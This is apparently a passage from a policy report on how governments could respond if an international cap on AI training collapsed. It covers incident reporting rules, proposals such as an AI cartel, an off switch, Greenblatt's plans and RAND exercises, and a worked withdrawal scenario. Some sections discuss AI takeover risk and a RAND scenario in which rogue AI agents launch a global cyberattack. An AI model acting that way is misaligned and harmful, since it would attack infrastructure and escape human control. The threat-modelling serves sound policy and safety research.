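Governments have begun to add AI to their emergency plans, mostly by requiring companies to report incidents. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for federal agencies to include AI in their procedures for responding to cyberattacks. A California law gives developers of frontier AI 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

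The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code published in 2025 gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. China added AI safety to its national emergency response plan in 2025, and its cyber rules give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a major incident. Britain's 2023 risk register listed AI as a chronic risk, meaning one that causes harm over a long period. A sudden AI emergency would probably go to COBR, the government's general crisis committee.

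These arrangements would help a government learn that an AI system had shut down a hospital on its territory, but they would help less if a rival abandoned a treaty. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the United States and China might notify each other of accidents during research and deliberate attacks using AI. An openly announced training run would not fall into either category.

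Canada's government has considered a wider range of futures. In spring 2025, its Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full-day scenario exercise with CIGI, a Canadian think tank. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* presents the findings as preliminary and urges governments to start preparing now for the most difficult scenarios.

### What researchers have proposed

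#### The AI cartel

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe argue that even rivals would rather be able to tell each other's military AI from civilian AI. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would agree on standards for telling the two apart, which could include safety protocols, watermarks and special hardware. Governments could pay more for products that met the standards, help companies with the cost, and shut other companies out of their markets.

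This gives some companies a strong reason to join. A company with $30 billion of annual sales in markets that require the standard, and a 20% profit margin, would earn $6 billion a year there, so it would comply if compliance cost less than that. At the same margin, a company with only $5 billion of sales there would lose $1 billion a year by refusing. Many Chinese AI companies might be closer to the second case, especially if American restrictions had already shut them out.

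No event would trigger the cartel, because it would have to exist before a crisis. Its editors see it as replacing a technical problem with a political one, and the political problem would probably be hardest to solve after a collapse. Pax Silica also brings together states and companies, but it excludes China, so its standards couldn't make Chinese military AI any easier to recognise.

#### Plans for different levels of political will

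In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) considers what could still be done if governments cared too little about safety. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Plan A relies on strong international cooperation to provide ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years. In Plan C, a leading company has only its own lead of two to nine months and uses it to make AI safe enough to take over further safety research.

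In Plan D, a small team inside a company does this work with limited computing power. In Plan E, hardly anyone attempts it, so the priority is to persuade more people to care. Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. He concludes that most effort should go into improving Plans C and D, which depend mainly on the leaders and staff of AI companies.

If a cap collapsed, governments could not follow Plan A, at least for a while, and would have to fall back on one of the others. Plan B would be difficult for the United States because its current lead over China is only about seven months. It would have to widen that lead by improving its security, restricting China's supply of chips or sabotaging Chinese projects. Plan C requires a company to be well ahead of its American competitors too. These plans are meant to keep AI under control, so they address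 the risk of war only indirectly.

MIRI's governance team compares four courses in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. Companies could race under light regulation, the United States could run a national project to build superintelligence first, or states could hold each other back by threatening sabotage. The fourth course, which the team prefers, is to build an "off switch" and use it to halt dangerous development. The switch would consist of the laws, monitoring and technical controls needed to find AI chips and shut down forbidden work. A government could build it before deciding whether to use it, so it would be useful in a race as well as under an agreement. But it would take time to build, and it wouldn't stop companies in other countries.

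The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a more detailed plan, in which the American and Chinese governments agree on a slowdown that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project thinks a covert effort to break the agreement would have less than a 10% chance of winning. A reader objected that China could sign, cheat and benefit even if its secret project failed, because the agreement would still have slowed the United States.

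In the repeated game with a lasting prize, the payoffs already include the benefit of racing while the other side holds back. If a secret project has a 10% chance of winning, cheating has a payoff of about 25, compared with 30 for keeping the rule. Cheating would be the better choice for a government that cared much more about slowing its rival than these payoffs assume.

A government could also start regulating alone. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests beginning with American regulation and extending it to other countries later. This would also slow China somewhat, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from. After an international framework collapses, such regulation could preserve some restraint at home, but only if the government didn't repeal it to catch up.

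#### RAND's crisis exercises

RAND has tested how American officials might react to sudden developments in AI. Girven reports 52 two-hour runs of nine scenarios in about a year, totaling more than 1,400 player-hours, or about 13 players per run.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the scenario closest to a collapse, Two Moonshots. Players act as senior officials advising the president. They first learn that China has started a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. Then an American company announces that it has reached AGI and asks for government support.

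Across six runs, the players' advice depended on what they feared most. Those who worried mainly about falling behind wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted to act so quickly that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures. They all needed someone to judge whether the technical claims were true.

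In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) four times ran a different scenario, in which rogue AI agents carry out a global cyberattack. Players chose incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread. They wanted stronger infrastructure, faster analysis and a detailed response plan in place before any such attack.

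These exercises are good at revealing decisions that officials haven't prepared for. They are weaker evidence of what a real president would do, because the players had two hours and faced no real consequences.

| Plan | Trigger | Who acts | First steps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI cartel | None, since it has to exist beforehand | Leading states and companies | Agree on a standard and reward companies that meet it | Rivals have to cooperate |
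| Greenblatt's Plan B | The US government decides to buy time | US government | Secure a long lead and spend it on safety | The present lead is too short |
| Greenblatt's Plan C | A company is willing to use its lead for safety | Leading AI company | Move staff and chips to safety work | A close competitor leaves little time |
| MIRI's off switch | Governments decide that AI may have to stop | Governments | Locate chips and prepare to shut down forbidden work | Slow to build |
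| *AI 2040* | Two governments accept the danger | The United States and China | Agree on a verified slowdown | They may disagree about who should stay ahead |
| RAND's exercises | An imagined crisis | Players acting as US officials | Check the facts and advise the president | They produce lessons, not a ready plan |

### If a major power walked out

Suppose B stopped a training run at 10^26 operations when the cap took effect. Two years later, it announces its withdrawal and restarts the run the same day, aiming for 5 × 10^26. The agreement requires four months' notice, so B is also breaking it. B has 100,000 H100s and needs 116 days to finish the run, then about a month to prepare the model for use. A has about five months before B can use the model, and it has all the measures that the United States has today.

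| When | What A has to do | Where it could find an action | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | Check what B is really doing | Inspectors, if they are still there, and intelligence agencies | A team with the authority to judge technical claims |
| First day | Ask B to explain | An incident channel | Any rule for a deliberate breach |
| First day | Tell its own companies whether the cap still applies | Domestic pacing rules, if it has any | A standing order for this case |
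| First month | Cut off B's supply of chips and rented computing | Chip controls | A version that takes effect at once |
| First month | Act together with allies | Pax Silica | An agreed joint response |
| First month | Prepare for attacks by B's new model | Existing cyber defences | A deadline for fixing the worst faults |
| First year | Decide how to use its lead | Greenblatt's Plans B and C | A decision on how much to spend on safety |
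| First year | Offer B a way back | Talks on verification | Agreed terms for returning |

#### The first day

B completes less than 1% of the remaining run in a day and about 6% in a week. A therefore has a few days to check the facts, and the main danger on the first day is that A overreacts. A knows from B's announcement who is responsible, which the players in RAND's cyberattack scenario couldn't establish. But A still has to judge whether the new model would give B a lasting advantage or only a temporary lead.

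A's companies need instructions more urgently. If the government says nothing, each may assume that its competitors are about to start larger training runs and start its own. Neither the White House Accord nor the November chip rule includes instructions for this situation. A could pass a law in advance that keeps the cap in force at home for, say, 14 days after another party leaves. B would complete 12% of its remaining run in that time, so A would lose little by waiting.

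#### The first month

Chip controls can't take away the chips B already holds, but A could cut off the ones B rents abroad. Suppose the rented chips make up a quarter of those in B's run. If A cut them off on the first day, the run would take 154 days instead of 116. If A gave foreign data centres 90 days to comply, as the November rule does, the run would take 124 days, so the grace period would reduce the delay from 38 days to eight.

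Officials may take longer than a month to agree among themselves. Four US government agencies wanted to put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist, but the Commerce Department, which was in charge, had not done so, according to The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips*. The department later said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule. A government that needed weeks to decide about one company might take much of its five months to decide how to treat a whole country.

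A can start on its defences without waiting for that decision. If its hospitals and power companies fixed 20% of their remaining serious software faults each month, they would have fixed 67% by the time B's model was ready. Starting two months late would reduce that to 49%. A's AI companies could also use the time to protect their models from theft.

#### The first year

B can use its first forbidden model for the last seven months of the year. By then, chip controls matter mainly for what B trains next, which they can delay substantially. Suppose B's stock of chips would double every six months without the controls, reaching 400,000 by the end of the year. If the controls blocked half of the new chips, B would have 250,000, and a training run ten times larger than the first would take 19 months instead of 12.

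Within the first year, A also has to decide whether to race or try to restore the cap. Greenblatt suggests how A could use a lead for safety, but his plans don't settle what A should offer B. A new agreement would have to specify whether B could keep its model, whether A could train one of the same size first, and which extra inspections B would accept. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a violator could accept more intrusive inspections, which covers part of this. Some of these terms would be easier to write into the original agreement, before either side knew which would leave.

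### Preparing to win without giving up on restraint

Some of these measures could make a later agreement harder to reach. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the case for accepting that risk, arguing that the United States and its allies have to stay ahead of authoritarian governments because AI could soon allow repression on an unprecedented scale and change the balance of power between nations. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies, so it gains commercially from this policy, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. A lead can also help with safety, because in Gan's model a leader can pause for longer if its rival needs more time to catch up.

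One argument against denying chips to a rival is that it makes verification harder. Inspectors can account for chips today because a few companies make nearly all of them. The longer a country keeps chips from its rival, the more reason the rival has to smuggle them and build its own factories, which the first country may never get to inspect. Denial also makes allies uneasy. On 3 December, ASML, Airbus, Siemens and five other European companies presented plans to make Europe less dependent on American and Chinese technology.

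It could also leave the two sides further apart on the terms of an agreement. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that verification can't settle who should stay ahead. Washington would probably reject a deal that let Chinese companies catch up, while Beijing would see one that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment.

A larger lead could prevent a deal if the side that is ahead comes to insist on keeping most of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A will sign if it keeps a lead of at least four months, and B will sign if A's lead is no more than six. If the lead is five months, they can agree. If chip denial widens it to nine, B will refuse unless A lets it catch up by three months, which A could still accept because it would keep a six-month lead. But if A has grown used to its larger lead and insists on keeping eight months,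 no agreement is possible. Qian found that people in Washington rarely name a lead that would be enough, which suggests that this is a real danger.

The events of November are weak evidence that denial and diplomacy can continue together. China called the new chip rule economic coercion and threatened "necessary measures". Tseng (2026), in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*, reports that China also criticised the San Francisco Declaration and objected to "exclusive groupings". Trump and Xi still met three days after the rule's release and reached their understanding on military AI. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, neither Trump's opening remarks to Xi nor China's account of the meeting mentioned chips. But the understanding required very little of either government, so it doesn't show that China would accept a costly cap under the same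 pressure.

A government could reduce the conflict by stating what would end its restrictions. If it promised to sell a rival a certain number of chips in exchange for inspections, the restrictions would give the rival a reason to return to the agreement. The United States hasn't clearly done this. Trump told Fox News that he might let Nvidia sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when newer chips have overtaken them. That would ease the restriction without requiring any restraint from China in return.

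Governments can also prepare for a race and an agreement at the same time. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that the United States expand its electricity supply, build more data centres and protect AI models better against theft. It also wants American officials to use their AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures and write joint guidelines for managing rapid progress in AI. The added capacity and security would strengthen the United States in a race, and the work with China would make an agreement quicker to set up if both governments later wanted one.

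Defences against cyber and biological attacks involve less of a trade-off. Fearon thinks AI's main threat to national security may come from individuals and small groups who use it to make biological, chemical or radiological weapons, or to turn a society against itself. A cap that both A and B obeyed wouldn't remove that threat, because such groups could use models that already exist. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that better defences also help a country compete, because the costs of accidents and misuse reduce what it gains from AI.

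Cyber defence could still alarm a rival. An AI system that finds faults in A's power grid could also find them in B's, and a country that felt safe from retaliation might be more willing to attack. Biological defence is less likely to cause alarm. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises, with 119 participants, in which someone accidentally released a virus designed by AI and caused a pandemic. If infections doubled every four days, finding such an outbreak 12 days sooner would mean that one-eighth as many people were infected when it was found. A could warn B of an outbreak even during a race, and would have a selfish reason to, since an outbreak that B contained would be less likely to reach A.
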